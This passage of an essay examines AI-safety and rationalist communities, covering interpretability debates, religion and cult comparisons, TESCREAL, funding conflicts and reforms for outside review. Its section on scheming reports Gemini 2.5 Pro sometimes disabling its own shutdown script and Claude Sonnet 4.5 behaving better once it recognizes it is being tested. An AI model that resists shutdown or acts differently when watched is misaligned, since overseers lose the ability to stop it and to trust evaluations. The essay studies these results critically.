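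Defenders of interpretability research have several replies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in 2025 for more of this work and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He also thinks interpretability could help scientists learn from models that make accurate biological predictions nobody understands. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Nanda, suggests that even partial understanding, such as detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time, would help if researchers combined it with other methods. One commenter on the DeepMind post objected to the retreat, asking how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should keep pursuing the ambitious version of interpretability.

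Another commenter blamed the earlier enthusiasm on a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. Deference may well have contributed, but interpretability also offers elegant puzzles, which attract mathematically minded people whoever recommends them. DeepMind's team says that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are biased toward fancy techniques. Prominent people in AI safety had also been expressing doubts for years. Hendrycks, for example, left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems in 2021.

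The clearest harm from insularity here is probably delay. DeepMind's team thinks its progress on sparse autoencoders was much slower than it could have been because it didn't use practical tests early enough. Researchers who knew the history of probes would have had a reason to insist on such tests from the start. Still, the team changed direction within about two years and published its reasons, so the field's insularity did not stop the team from noticing the problem.

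### Scheming and the chimpanzees

An AI is scheming if it hides its real aims from the people overseeing it, perhaps by behaving well until it has a chance to act freely. Safety researchers predicted this long before they had an AI capable of it. They now test for it by putting a model in an invented situation, such as an office where it learns that someone plans to replace it, and watching what it does.

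*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares these experiments with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The researchers who raised the apes were eager for them to talk, and reported striking examples of what looked like sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace also hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim would learn language, but after studying the videotapes he concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers' signs to get rewards.

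Transformer quotes the paper's warning that concerned researchers may read too much into apparently rogue behavior. The paper says that most claims of such behavior come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that already expected powerful AI soon. It treats the risk as serious and calls for stricter experiments for that reason. Researchers also have an incentive to publish these claims, because a model that plots against its makers gets more attention than one that works as intended.

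A DeepMind experiment supports the warning. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. The model could see the shutdown script and sometimes disabled the script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning showed that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down, although its behavior looked like self-protection. When the team added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time.

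Google sells Gemini and has a reason to prefer the innocent explanation, but other people can check that explanation fairly easily by changing the instructions in the same way. The result doesn't explain every case of apparent scheming, and an AI that disables its own shutdown because it is confused could still do damage.

A case from Anthropic points the other way. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behavior fell to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity corresponding to this awareness and partly suppressed it, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. This suggests that the model behaved differently because it recognized the tests, which a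 chimpanzee copying signs for treats does not do.

This shows that a model can behave better when it thinks someone is testing it, a possibility that had worried safety researchers for years. It doesn't prove that the model had a secret long-term goal, which a full case of scheming would require. The researchers' expectations could lead them to mistake Gemini's confusion for rebellion, but also gave them a reason to distrust a perfect score.

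## What the cases share and how far the comparison with religion holds

Alignment research is the last of the eight cases. The table below compares all eight on four dynamics from the study of religion and on how far each case changed what people researched. "Strong" means there is good evidence that the dynamic mattered, "weak" means there is little sign of it, and "unknown" means accounts conflict or nobody has looked closely enough. These ratings are judgments, and a careful reader could reasonably disagree with several.

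| Case | Charisma | Commitment | Schism | Insularity | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Leverage Research | Unknown | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| The Zizians | Unknown | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Effective altruism and FTX | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Unknown | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
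| Effective accelerationism | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| The "AI 2027" forecasters | Weak | Weak | Weak | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alignment research | Unknown | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |

Heavy commitment doesn't seem to explain why research gets distorted. The Zizians gave up far more than alignment researchers do, and there is no sign that they changed anyone's research agenda. Alignment researchers with ordinary jobs missed lessons from older research because they mostly read one another's work. Insularity matches the last column better, though OpenAI is an exception. Its staff have plenty of outside contacts, but the company decides what they may publish.

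Control over publication, as at MIRI and OpenAI, distorts research most directly, because it keeps finished work from outside critics. Deference and dependence on funders may affect more people, but their effects are harder to trace.

Among both safety advocates and accelerationists, believers hand out much of the money and tend to back people who share their outlook.

Long, tense sessions about members' failings, combined with the loss of outside friends, appear mainly in small groups that lived together. One of Brennan's interviewees remembered ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip meant you intended to let your comrades down. Brennan thinks five hours of emotional processing can make any conflict feel very important and impossible to solve, even if everyone means well.

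### How common is the trouble?

Most of these groups attracted attention because something went wrong. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups seem to have done no harm. Nobody knows how many similar groups existed that journalists had no reason to cover.

Benton House, the first rationalist group house, is a useful comparison because it combined communal living, a mission to save the world and a vulnerable recruit, and the recruit came out better off. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community. He used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He is now a programmer who donates to charity. People from Benton House and similar groups remember learning to drive, getting a first programming job and scrambling about thirty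 eggs in a wok.

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. A murder with an unusual philosophical justification attracts more attention, but that doesn't mean such murders are common.

Killings should be the easiest harm to count, but whether the community has had unusually many depends on who counts as a member. Authorities link the Zizians to six deaths, but two of the dead were Zizians themselves, which leaves four alleged victims. Americans commit roughly six homicides a year for every 100,000 people. Over 15 years, that rate would produce about one killing in a community of 1,000, four or five in a community of 5,000, and 45 in a community of 50,000. Four deaths is therefore high if the community is only the Bay Area's inner circle, but very low if it includes everyone who regularly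 reads LessWrong.

Even these comparisons are too crude. Rationalists tend to be well educated, and well-educated people kill less often than the average American, so the expected number of killings should be lower. On the other hand, one tiny group, the Zizians, accounts for all four alleged killings, so they are weak evidence about everyone else. The Zizians had also broken with the community by then. Anyone who counts them as members should also count the many people who drifted away and never hurt anybody.

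The one figure for lesser harms is a rough estimate from Leverage's own inquiry that 7 to 12 percent of members may have had very negative experiences. In a 2021 survey for the International Labour Organization, about 23 percent of workers worldwide said they had experienced violence or harassment at work. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey covered people's whole careers and asked about violence and harassment rather than very negative experiences in general. For a proper comparison, someone would have to ask former members of Leverage and former employees of other young organizations the same questions.

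Members' circumstances matter too. According to Brennan, most members of the dysfunctional groups were in precarious positions. They were, for example, mentally ill, out of work or barely able to afford somewhere to sleep. Some of them might have had a crisis anywhere, but people in trouble are also easier to mistreat. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organization, and that a major reason is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave.

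No published work compares the rate of abuse or violence per member in these communities with the rate in a similar subculture or workplace. Without that comparison, the cases can show how harm happened, but not whether it happens more often in these communities than elsewhere.

### A religion, a cult or neither

A group can resemble a religion without believing in a god. Rationalists have founding texts, a story about how the world might end, a mission to prevent it, a vocabulary that outsiders struggle to follow, and a winter holiday. A writer for The New Atlantis attended a "Secular Solstice" in New York in 2018, where participants lit battery-operated candles and then put them out to represent the end of superstition. In near darkness, the organizers invited everyone to meditate on the finality of death and the nonexistence of God. They offered the hope that science might prolong life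 or abolish death.

*Yes, Rationalism is a Cult* makes a harsher charge, though it says the cult is unintentional. It argues that LessWrong's voting system is better than the alternatives but still hardens the community's existing ideology. If readers vote up what they agree with, newcomers mostly see the accepted view. A commenter objected that any group gives insiders more influence than outsiders, and joked about a "culty" Safeway supermarket that left its competitors no space to advertise. The reply was that nearly every large group does have such habits, but that they matter more among rationalists because people change careers over these ideas, which nobody does for Safeway.

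Members often answer that the community doesn't feel like a cult. *No rationalism is not a cult* makes the good point that Mormons don't feel they are in one either. It adds that every group shows one or two of the usual warning signs, and that the reader's employer probably shows more than the Mormon church does.

Defenders have better arguments than how the community feels from inside. One is that members criticize it in public. LessWrong hosts a page called *Criticisms of the rationalist movement*, which reports that people have often called the site a cult with Yudkowsky as its leader. The page also uses the spelling "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter shifted 13 places in the alphabet. Members adopted it partly so that they could discuss the charge without search engines connecting the site with the word.

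Public self-criticism is good evidence against a closed, authoritarian group, but it doesn't distinguish rationalism from religion. Mormon scholars have run an independent journal since 1966, and Jewish scholars have argued over their texts for about two thousand years. Most rationalists have ordinary jobs and outside friends, which also counts against calling the community a high-demand group, but the same is true of most Methodists. Brennan finds the community remarkably functional on the whole, though with the usual gossip.

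A more important difference is that people can check forecasts about AI against events, but that isn't true of everything these communities believe. Nobody can safely test whether a superhuman AI would kill everyone, and no experiment will show whether a galaxy full of digital minds would be good.

Critics also compare the optimists to believers. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of AI executives' language, describes a doctrine that technology is better than every other way of solving problems, sometimes held with "quasi-religious faith", and counts effective accelerationism as one expression of it. "Faith" here seems to mean great confidence. Accelerationists resemble a religion less than rationalists do, because they have no founding scripture that members study for years and few rituals beyond parties.

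The wider rationalist community therefore has a lot in common with a religion and little with a cult, but a few of the small groups that came out of it were clearly high-demand groups.

### The TESCREAL argument

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru think safety advocates and accelerationists belong to the same secular religion. They call it TESCREAL, after seven overlapping movements and ideas:

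- transhumanism
- extropianism, the first organized transhumanist movement
- singularitarianism, which expects self-improving AI to transform the world
- cosmism, which hopes to spread through space and re-engineer the universe
- rationalism
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously

In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres describes spending about a decade promoting longtermism before turning against it in 2019.

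In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres writes that atheists invented the new religion because they missed the meaning and hope that the old ones had provided. It promises eternal life and a heaven that people build themselves. The company Alcor will freeze the bodies of those who die too soon, in the hope of reviving them. AGI takes the place of God, or of a demon if it turns on its makers. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but thinks profit alone can't explain why companies are trying to build AGI.

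In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that doomers and accelerationists differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everybody. Torres also said that the acronym TESCREAL began as a convenience. The paper they were writing kept returning to people such as Nick Bostrom, who had links to nearly every movement on the list, and naming all the movements each time was tiring.

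Gebru was most interested in eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page published by DAIR, the research institute she founded, traces the values behind much of the drive for AGI to the British and American eugenics movement. It argues that this is why racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those building AGI, and that the systems they build harm marginalized groups. Torres points out that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

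*Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up the argument and adds that fear of an apocalypse drives believers to build AGI first rather than stopping them from building it. That fairly describes some founders of AI companies, but not MIRI, which wants everyone to stop.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the label captures something. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything in AI policy, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that our descendants should spread across the stars. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs the label covers as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman,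 and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has said he has never met a cosmist.

Torres also defines "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same article, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone linked to more than one of its ideologies. The second definition includes an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and attends rationalist meetups, whatever they think about immortality or space. Claims about what TESCREALists want may be true of people who meet the first definition but false of many who meet only the second.

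People can also worry about AI without accepting the bundle. If there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill everyone alive, the expected death toll is 80 million, which is reason enough to be concerned. Torres emphasizes the longtermist argument that extinction would prevent trillions of future lives. Brennan argues that the real disagreement with Torres is about the facts, because someone who expects dangerous AI within 30 years will worry about it with or without longtermism.

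Torres left the movement in anger and Brennan belongs to it, so neither is a neutral judge. Torres has the stronger case on shared history and assumptions, while Brennan has the stronger case on what individual members believe.

### Where a belief comes from

According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some AI ethics researchers think that the influence of these ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. If they mean that alignment researchers are wrong about AI because of who first had the ideas, they are committing the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief false because of its origin. For example, Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced statistical correlation, which works regardless of his politics.

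Gebru and Torres can avoid the fallacy, because much of their argument is about attitudes and harms today. A history of eugenics is a reason to look for prejudice in AI companies, but a critic needs evidence about current staff and products to show that it is there.

Arguments from origin are also easy to use against the people who make them. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' hostility to technology and progress back to ideas long associated with the political right. A commenter who defended the post agreed that it probably worked better as a "sophisticated troll". Even if its history is accurate, that doesn't show that Gebru or Torres is wrong about AI.

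The way a belief spreads can still weaken one reason for holding it. Suppose someone thinks AI will kill everyone only because their ten closest friends think so, and then learns that the friends would have believed it whether or not it was true. The friends' agreement is then no longer evidence, and the person should return to what they would have thought without it, not conclude that AI is safe. The same applies to someone whose only source for the claim that the risk is negligible is people who own shares in AI companies. Faster AI could save millions of lives even if accelerationists adopted their view because the memes were funny or because it made engineers feel like heroes.

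### What the comparison predicts

Many of the patterns that look religious, including recruitment through friends, schism and deference to founders, also occur in ordinary organizations. Lawyers and campaign workers find jobs through friends. Eight engineers left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to start a rival company, and socialist parties have split over doctrine for more than a century. These patterns therefore give little reason to compare the communities to religions rather than to companies or political movements.

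The religious comparison is more useful when it predicts something different. If saving the world from AI has the role that salvation has in a religion, people who are told they can't contribute should see this as a judgment on their worth and try to purify themselves. Someone rejected by a law firm is disappointed and looks for another job. Brennan describes something close to the religious pattern. Some people believe that their depression or procrastination is keeping them from preventing human extinction, and they will do almost anything to fix it. Many of the tense conversations about psychology begin with people in this position. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians called the sense that every action matters "a great trigger for becoming obsessed with whether you're a bad person". But revolutionary parties have also demanded self-criticism, so this evidence distinguishes these groups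 from companies better than from political movements.

The comparison also implies that people who leave may need a new source of meaning, not just a new job. The New Atlantis describes "postrationalists", many of them former rationalists and effective altruists, who have taken up Buddhism, Tarot or invented rituals. One of them lost his evangelical faith before he joined the rationalists. Tyler Alterman, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared his time there to a vitamin deficiency. He wanted friends he liked, rather than friends screened for their usefulness in reducing existential risk. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a former employee of CFAR, writes about how rationalism led her to Catholicism.

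These accounts fit the prediction, but they also suggest that rationalism didn't meet the needs that religions usually meet, since its members left still looking for a way to meet them. The article is about spiritual seekers, so it leaves out people who quit and didn't seek a spiritual replacement. A survey of former members could show how many looked for one.

A long stall in AI progress would be a better test of the comparison with religion. Most people in an ordinary profession would retrain as jobs disappeared, whereas a religion would keep a devoted core who stayed on for little or no pay and explained why the great change was still coming. AI has kept improving quickly, so nobody has yet had to choose between leaving and staying on those terms.

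## Institutions that keep such communities open to correction

A community can resemble a religion and still find its mistakes, as long as outsiders can check its work and members can object without losing their homes or careers. The institutions that make this possible mostly come from science, business and communal living, and few have been properly tested in the communities around AI.

### Outside review and replication

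A reviewer who learned the subject elsewhere may question an assumption that everyone inside an insular group shares. Peer-reviewed conferences provide a limited check of this kind, since reviewers criticize papers but rarely repeat the experiments. Safety researchers already use these conferences more than their reputation suggests. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers since 2020 that matched only their safety keywords, though many probably came from engineers with no link to LessWrong or effective altruism.

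Contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on fairly few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from their network of 4,564, the share of co-author ties within a category rose from 83 to 90 percent. A regular joint conference would let people from the two fields meet without an introduction from a well-connected colleague.

Replication is a harder test, because a second team repeats the work and sees whether it gets the same result. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University wants this to become routine, and in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers who followed it would:

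- publish their plans, code and data, or explain what they are holding back
- report failed experiments, funding and conflicts of interest
- claim no more than their evidence supports
- have an independent team try to verify any major safety claim
- keep data and models in a form that others can find and use
- invite critics to attack the work, and publish what the critics find
- keep a running list of what they don't know
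- separate findings from speculation, and say which decisions the findings can support

Navaie also looked for five related practices in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Nine papers discussed their limitations seriously, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and one met the standard for openness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim.

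Because the sample was only ten papers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share citing independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8 percent. If one alignment paper in five cited it, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 11 percent of the time. The pilot therefore makes it unlikely that most papers cite such checks, but it doesn't show whether the practice is almost unknown or merely uncommon. The interval also accounts only for sampling error. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so we can't know how often a second reader would have disagreed.

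The measure also misses replications done after a paper is published, which is when other teams usually do them, so a paper that five teams have replicated could still score zero. To find out how often anyone checks alignment research, someone would have to track papers for several years after publication.

In a separate trial, Navaie scored eight influential papers against the code itself, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each principle. The published averages for independent verification range from 0.75 to 1, or partial credit, in three of the four research areas, although Navaie writes that they were near zero in all four. The principle of reporting failed experiments, funding and conflicts of interest scored zero in every area, as did the principle of keeping a running list of uncertainties. A second person scored three of the papers and gave the same score as Navaie 83 percent of the time,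 so other people can probably apply the scheme.

Following the code mainly takes time, both for the researchers who document their work and for the people who try to break it. A company that follows it while its rivals don't may fall behind. Navaie suggests that conferences could require the checks, regulators could write them into their rules, or funders could reserve 5 to 10 percent of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. For Coefficient Giving, that would mean roughly $7 million to $13 million a year at its 2025 rate of giving. The code is still a proposal. The last stage of Navaie's plan for testing it is to find a conference, funder or laboratory willing to adopt it and compare the results with ordinary practice.

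### Keeping several approaches alive

A field can also go wrong by agreeing too soon. Wu and O'Connor give the example of stomach ulcers in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2021). In 1954 an influential study convinced researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and they settled on acid as the cause. The study was flawed, but nobody overturned it until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall in the 1980s.

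The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), shows how this can happen to careful people. Four medical researchers disagree about whether a new treatment is better than the old one, putting the chance at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each works on the treatment they think is more likely to be better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both get unlucky results, each of which would be one and a half times as likely if it were worse.

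If all four hear about both results, even the most optimistic drops to 46 percent, so everyone goes back to the old treatment and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the optimist had heard only about her own result, she would still be at about 56 percent and would try again.

Zollman simulated small groups of researchers thousands of times. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on an answer fastest, but they were wrong more often than groups arranged in a ring, where each person saw only two neighbors' results.

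This does not justify insularity, because members of an insular community are connected differently from people in the ring. In the ring, people trying different things hear from one another slowly, but good results eventually reach everyone. Members of an insular group hear from one another constantly and from outsiders rarely, so one mistaken result can convince them all. A secretive institute such as MIRI could in principle have kept an unfashionable approach alive for everyone's benefit, but only if it had eventually shared what it found.

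The ring's advantage also depends heavily on the model's settings. Zollman's two treatments worked 50 percent and 50.1 percent of the time, so they were extremely hard to tell apart. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with other values. In groups of six, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and almost disappeared at 53 percent. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original treatments, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group 99.1 percent of the time. However, the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that there is always a better remedy than restricting communication, such as collecting more data.

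In the overview *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) agrees that there is no simple answer to whether more connections are good or bad. The more dependable finding is that a group facing a hard problem does better if its members try different things for a while. Experiments with people give this some support. In one that Wu and O'Connor describe, teams of six developed technologies in stages. Teams whose members saw all of one another's work failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. Alignment looks like a hard problem in this sense, because clear results are scarce and researchers disagree about what would count as success.

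Funders can support a variety of approaches without isolating any researchers. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders set aside a small part of their money for approaches that look unpromising, give long grants to the groups working on them, or choose some projects by lottery so that nobody has to guess which of these approaches is best. Public funders in New Zealand and Switzerland have used lotteries for some science grants, while the main AI safety funders rely on their own judgment.

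Funding a variety of ideas means that some money goes to ideas that fail and that agreement comes later. Companies can also exploit disagreement. The tobacco industry funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. A community that funds dissenters should therefore find out where else their money comes from.

### Conflicts of interest and paid criticism

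Holding an unpopular view would be safer if there were several funders who made their own judgments, but by late 2026 AI safety still depended heavily on Coefficient. Disclosing conflicts of interest is a much easier reform. Transformer gives METR, which tests leading AI models, as an example of the ties involved. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded that center, and he is married to one of Coefficient's senior advisers on AI.

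According to Transformer's sources, people generally handle such ties in good faith. But readers can take them into account only if someone discloses them, as Transformer does when it names Coefficient as its main funder. The Long-Term Future Fund was already disclosing some of its grantmakers' personal ties in 2019. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, so a grantmaker whose housemate applies for money should also let someone else decide on the application.

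Effective altruists have paid for criticism as well. According to *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming*, the organizers set aside $100,000 for critiques submitted by September 1, 2022, with top prizes of $20,000. They ended up giving $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* praises them for paying for public criticism at all, but urges readers to notice which kinds the organizers said they wouldn't reward. Another critic looked through the winning entries and thought most weren't really criticizing effective altruism.

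In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) ran a contest for essays that might change its views about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes it as a spiritual successor to a defunct FTX Future Fund competition. Six winning entries shared $225,000, according to Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023). The contest drew 135 submissions, according to Jason Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, and Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute.

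The winning essays were more skeptical about AI risk than the judges were. In a comment, Schukraft said the essays hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The essays may not have been strong enough, or the judges may have been hard to persuade. A funder could learn more by having the judges write down their estimates before and after reading, and by letting outsiders pick some of the winners. Forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaborations already record whether anyone changes their mind.

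Contests also pay badly. In 2022 the average entry earned about $350, which is less than $9 an hour for an essay that took 40 hours. In 2023 the average was about $1,700. Such prizes mostly attract people who already have a critique and can afford to write it up. A researcher who wants to pursue a fundamentally different approach needs a salary for several years.

### Protecting people who object or leave

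Some mistakes and abuses are visible only to insiders, so a community needs members who can report them without suffering too much for it. A complaint body helps people who don't know that others have the same complaint. At Black Lotus, a follower could object to Brent Dill's behavior and never learn that others agreed. If they had all complained to the same outside person, that person would have seen the pattern.

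An investigator shouldn't work for, live with or depend on the people under investigation. Leverage's inquiry didn't meet this standard because a board member of a sister company ran it. The Centre for Effective Altruism has long had a community health team that takes complaints, which is useful in a movement where many people have no employer in common. But the organization shares funders with the people it may have to investigate. False accusations can also harm people, so a complaint body needs to hear the accused person's side, even if this slows the process and discourages some people from complaining.

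Whistleblower rules protect employees who go to the authorities. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids the largest AI developers to retaliate against safety staff who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, and requires these companies to provide a way to report anonymously. The law may not help a researcher who merely thinks a colleague's safety paper is misleading, and it doesn't cover a small nonprofit like Leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic had already moved away from exit agreements that barred criticism, after the press exposed OpenAI's in 2024. The case for all these protections comes mainly from what happened where they were missing, because hardly anyone has compared similar organizations with and without them.

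Brennan recommends keeping work, housing and therapy separate. Leverage supplied all three, so a member who fell out with colleagues could lose their job, home and therapist at once. Leverage's arrangement seemed sensible because shared housing saves a lot of money in the Bay Area, and such housing can go well, as it did at Benton House. A group that needs shared housing could at least put the lease in the residents' names.

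### Brennan's warning signs

Brennan considers it a mild warning sign if you spend most of your time with a group discussing psychology and social dynamics. It becomes a serious one if the conversations last many hours and crowd out other activities, are mostly about members' own feelings and relationships, or are tense and unpleasant. One interviewee had a simpler test for whether your project is a cult, which is whether "you leave both the office and the house regularly," if it has an office.

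The rest of Brennan's advice to individuals is mostly about staying in touch with the outside world. Brennan recommends doing things that can visibly succeed or fail, and having several groups of friends, including people who aren't rationalists. Brennan also suggests that before people accept something because everyone around them believes it, they check the argument themselves or ask someone they didn't meet through the group. Finally, Brennan advises people with nowhere else to go to be careful about joining a high-demand group.

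Brennan also advises people to distrust long, abstract chains of reasoning, especially ones that conclude that hurting someone is permissible or that nothing else matters. If an argument has ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 35 percent. This applies equally to elaborate arguments that AI will be safe and to those that it will kill everyone.

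Brennan suggests that community members stay friends with people in a troubled group without attacking them or making them defend the group, as Leverage's staff had to defend theirs at parties. Brennan also wants rationalists to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and to stop treating people who can't get one as though their lives were pointless. Another suggestion is to talk about "ethical injunctions", things such as murder that you shouldn't do even if you have a very good argument for them.

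Brennan developed this advice in hindsight, so it may fit future groups less well than the ones in the article. But most of it takes little effort, and people can follow it without waiting for their group to reform.

### Who makes the decisions

A founder whom nobody can overrule can keep a group on the wrong course for years. Rubin and colleagues studied how living communities share power by asking each one to rate its decision-making from 1 to 10 on 13 statements, such as whether it was fair to everyone. They got 215 usable responses, with an average score of 6.7. Communities that said they had no leader and that members were equal scored about 0.9 points higher than others, after adjustment for the communities' age, membership and commitment practices, such as oaths or signing over property. The number of commitment practices made no detectable difference to the score.

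Deciding by consensus didn't clearly help by itself either. Although 72 percent of communities said they used consensus, only 34 percent said their members were equal and had no leader. A group can require everyone's agreement and still follow someone nobody wants to contradict.

The survey is partly circular, because it measured success by satisfaction with decision-making. One person usually answered for the whole community, and may have been one of those in charge. Contented groups may also feel less need for a leader. A group can be satisfied with a process that leads it to wrong answers, so the survey is weak evidence about whether equality helps people find the truth.

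Giving every member an equal say would be slow, and a research group may have good reasons to let its most experienced people choose the projects. It can still give a board the power to overrule them. Many AI organizations have boards, and Effective Ventures planned separate ones for its projects after FTX collapsed, but board members can only act on what someone tells them.

The order in which people speak matters too. Zollman describes an experiment in which people guess whether a bag holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person draws three in private and then announces a guess. Suppose the first person draws two reds and a blue, and says red. The second draws two blues and a red, but knows the first must have drawn at least two reds, and so also says red. The third and fourth make the same draw as the second and also follow the others. All four say red, though together they drew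 seven blue marbles and only five red ones.

Groups in laboratory experiments waste information in this way. A research group can avoid some of the waste by taking a few minutes to have everyone write down an opinion, with reasons, before the founder speaks.

### A house, a funder and a founder

Fernhill is a hypothetical research group of 30 people. Its founder, Ruth, hires everyone and chooses the projects. A single donor provides the whole budget, and most of the staff live in a house that Fernhill rents. The group has developed a method for detecting when an AI is lying, but the method has a serious flaw.

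Five of the staff know the method well enough to spot the flaw, and each has a 40 percent chance of doing so. Anyone who speaks up risks losing their job, their home and most of their friends, so suppose that only one in ten of those who notice the flaw would say anything. Suppose also that separating people's homes from their jobs would raise that share to half, and that an outside team would have a 60 percent chance of finding the flaw and publishing it.

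| Change | Chance that the flaw comes out |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Ten people who know the method well, instead of five | 34% |
| Separate homes from jobs | 67% |
| Pay an outside team to test the method | 67% |
| Separate homes from jobs and pay an outside team | 87% |

These numbers are invented. The increase from one in ten to one in two may be too large, because an objector would still be risking a job and friendships. The table also treats the five insiders as independent. If they all learned the method from Ruth, they might all see the flaw or all miss it. Separating homes from jobs would then raise the chance to only 39 percent, because people can't report a flaw they haven't noticed. Adding the outside team would bring it to about 75 percent.

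Fernhill should therefore let the donor choose and pay the outside team, and give Ruth no power to stop the team from publishing. A second donor would help less at first, since that donor would probably ask Ruth or the first donor whether the method works. A complaint body could help someone whom Ruth had mistreated, but its staff couldn't judge a method for detecting lies. Independent test results would give a second donor or a new board evidence besides Ruth's reputation.

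### The same tests at an AI company

Employees of an AI company usually have their own homes and can often find work at a competitor. Leaving can still cost them equity, but companies can reduce that cost by guaranteeing that nobody will lose vested shares for criticizing them. Outside checking is harder to arrange. METR and similar groups test leading models, but outsiders need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the company can choose to invite them only where it expects to do well.

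Navaie proposes that an independent team check major safety claims chosen by lot. If a company makes 20 such claims and two are false, a team that tests five at random has a 45 percent chance of testing at least one false claim. If the company picks the five, the chance could be zero. Navaie also proposes that researchers disclose any special access to models or computing power that others would need to repeat their work.

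Companies that keep their own results private can still read everyone else's. Wu and O'Connor describe a model in which a small group does this and ends up with true beliefs more often than the researchers who share. Because the others have less evidence, they spend longer trying different options, and the secretive group learns from their attempts. As one remedy, Wu and O'Connor consider requiring companies to share research after a set period, which would preserve enough of the companies' advantage to give them a reason to pay for the research.

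### Dangerous knowledge and urgent work

MIRI kept its research private partly because it feared that publication would help people build dangerous AI. That fear can be reasonable, but secrecy can be partial. Under Navaie's code, researchers could publish everything, remove the sensitive parts, show the work only to vetted outsiders, or delay its release. Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and data on side effects.

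A committee would decide what to withhold. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert. Its members would sign a public record stating what kinds of material they were withholding and when they would reconsider. Anyone could appeal, and at least half of those hearing the appeal would have to be new to the case. MIRI could have shown its work to a few outside mathematicians in this way. Every extra reader might leak something, and a committee of friends might approve whatever the researcher wanted. But even two skeptical readers would have given MIRI's donors more to rely on than the researchers' reputations.

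The other objection is urgency. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing."

Suppose a three-month check would certainly catch a mistake that would otherwise waste a year of the field's time. If researchers have to stop work while they wait, the check saves time only if the result has more than a one in four chance of being wrong. If they can keep working, as they often can, a much smaller chance justifies the check. Someone who expects dangerous AI in two years also has more to lose from the mistake, since a wasted year would be half the time left.

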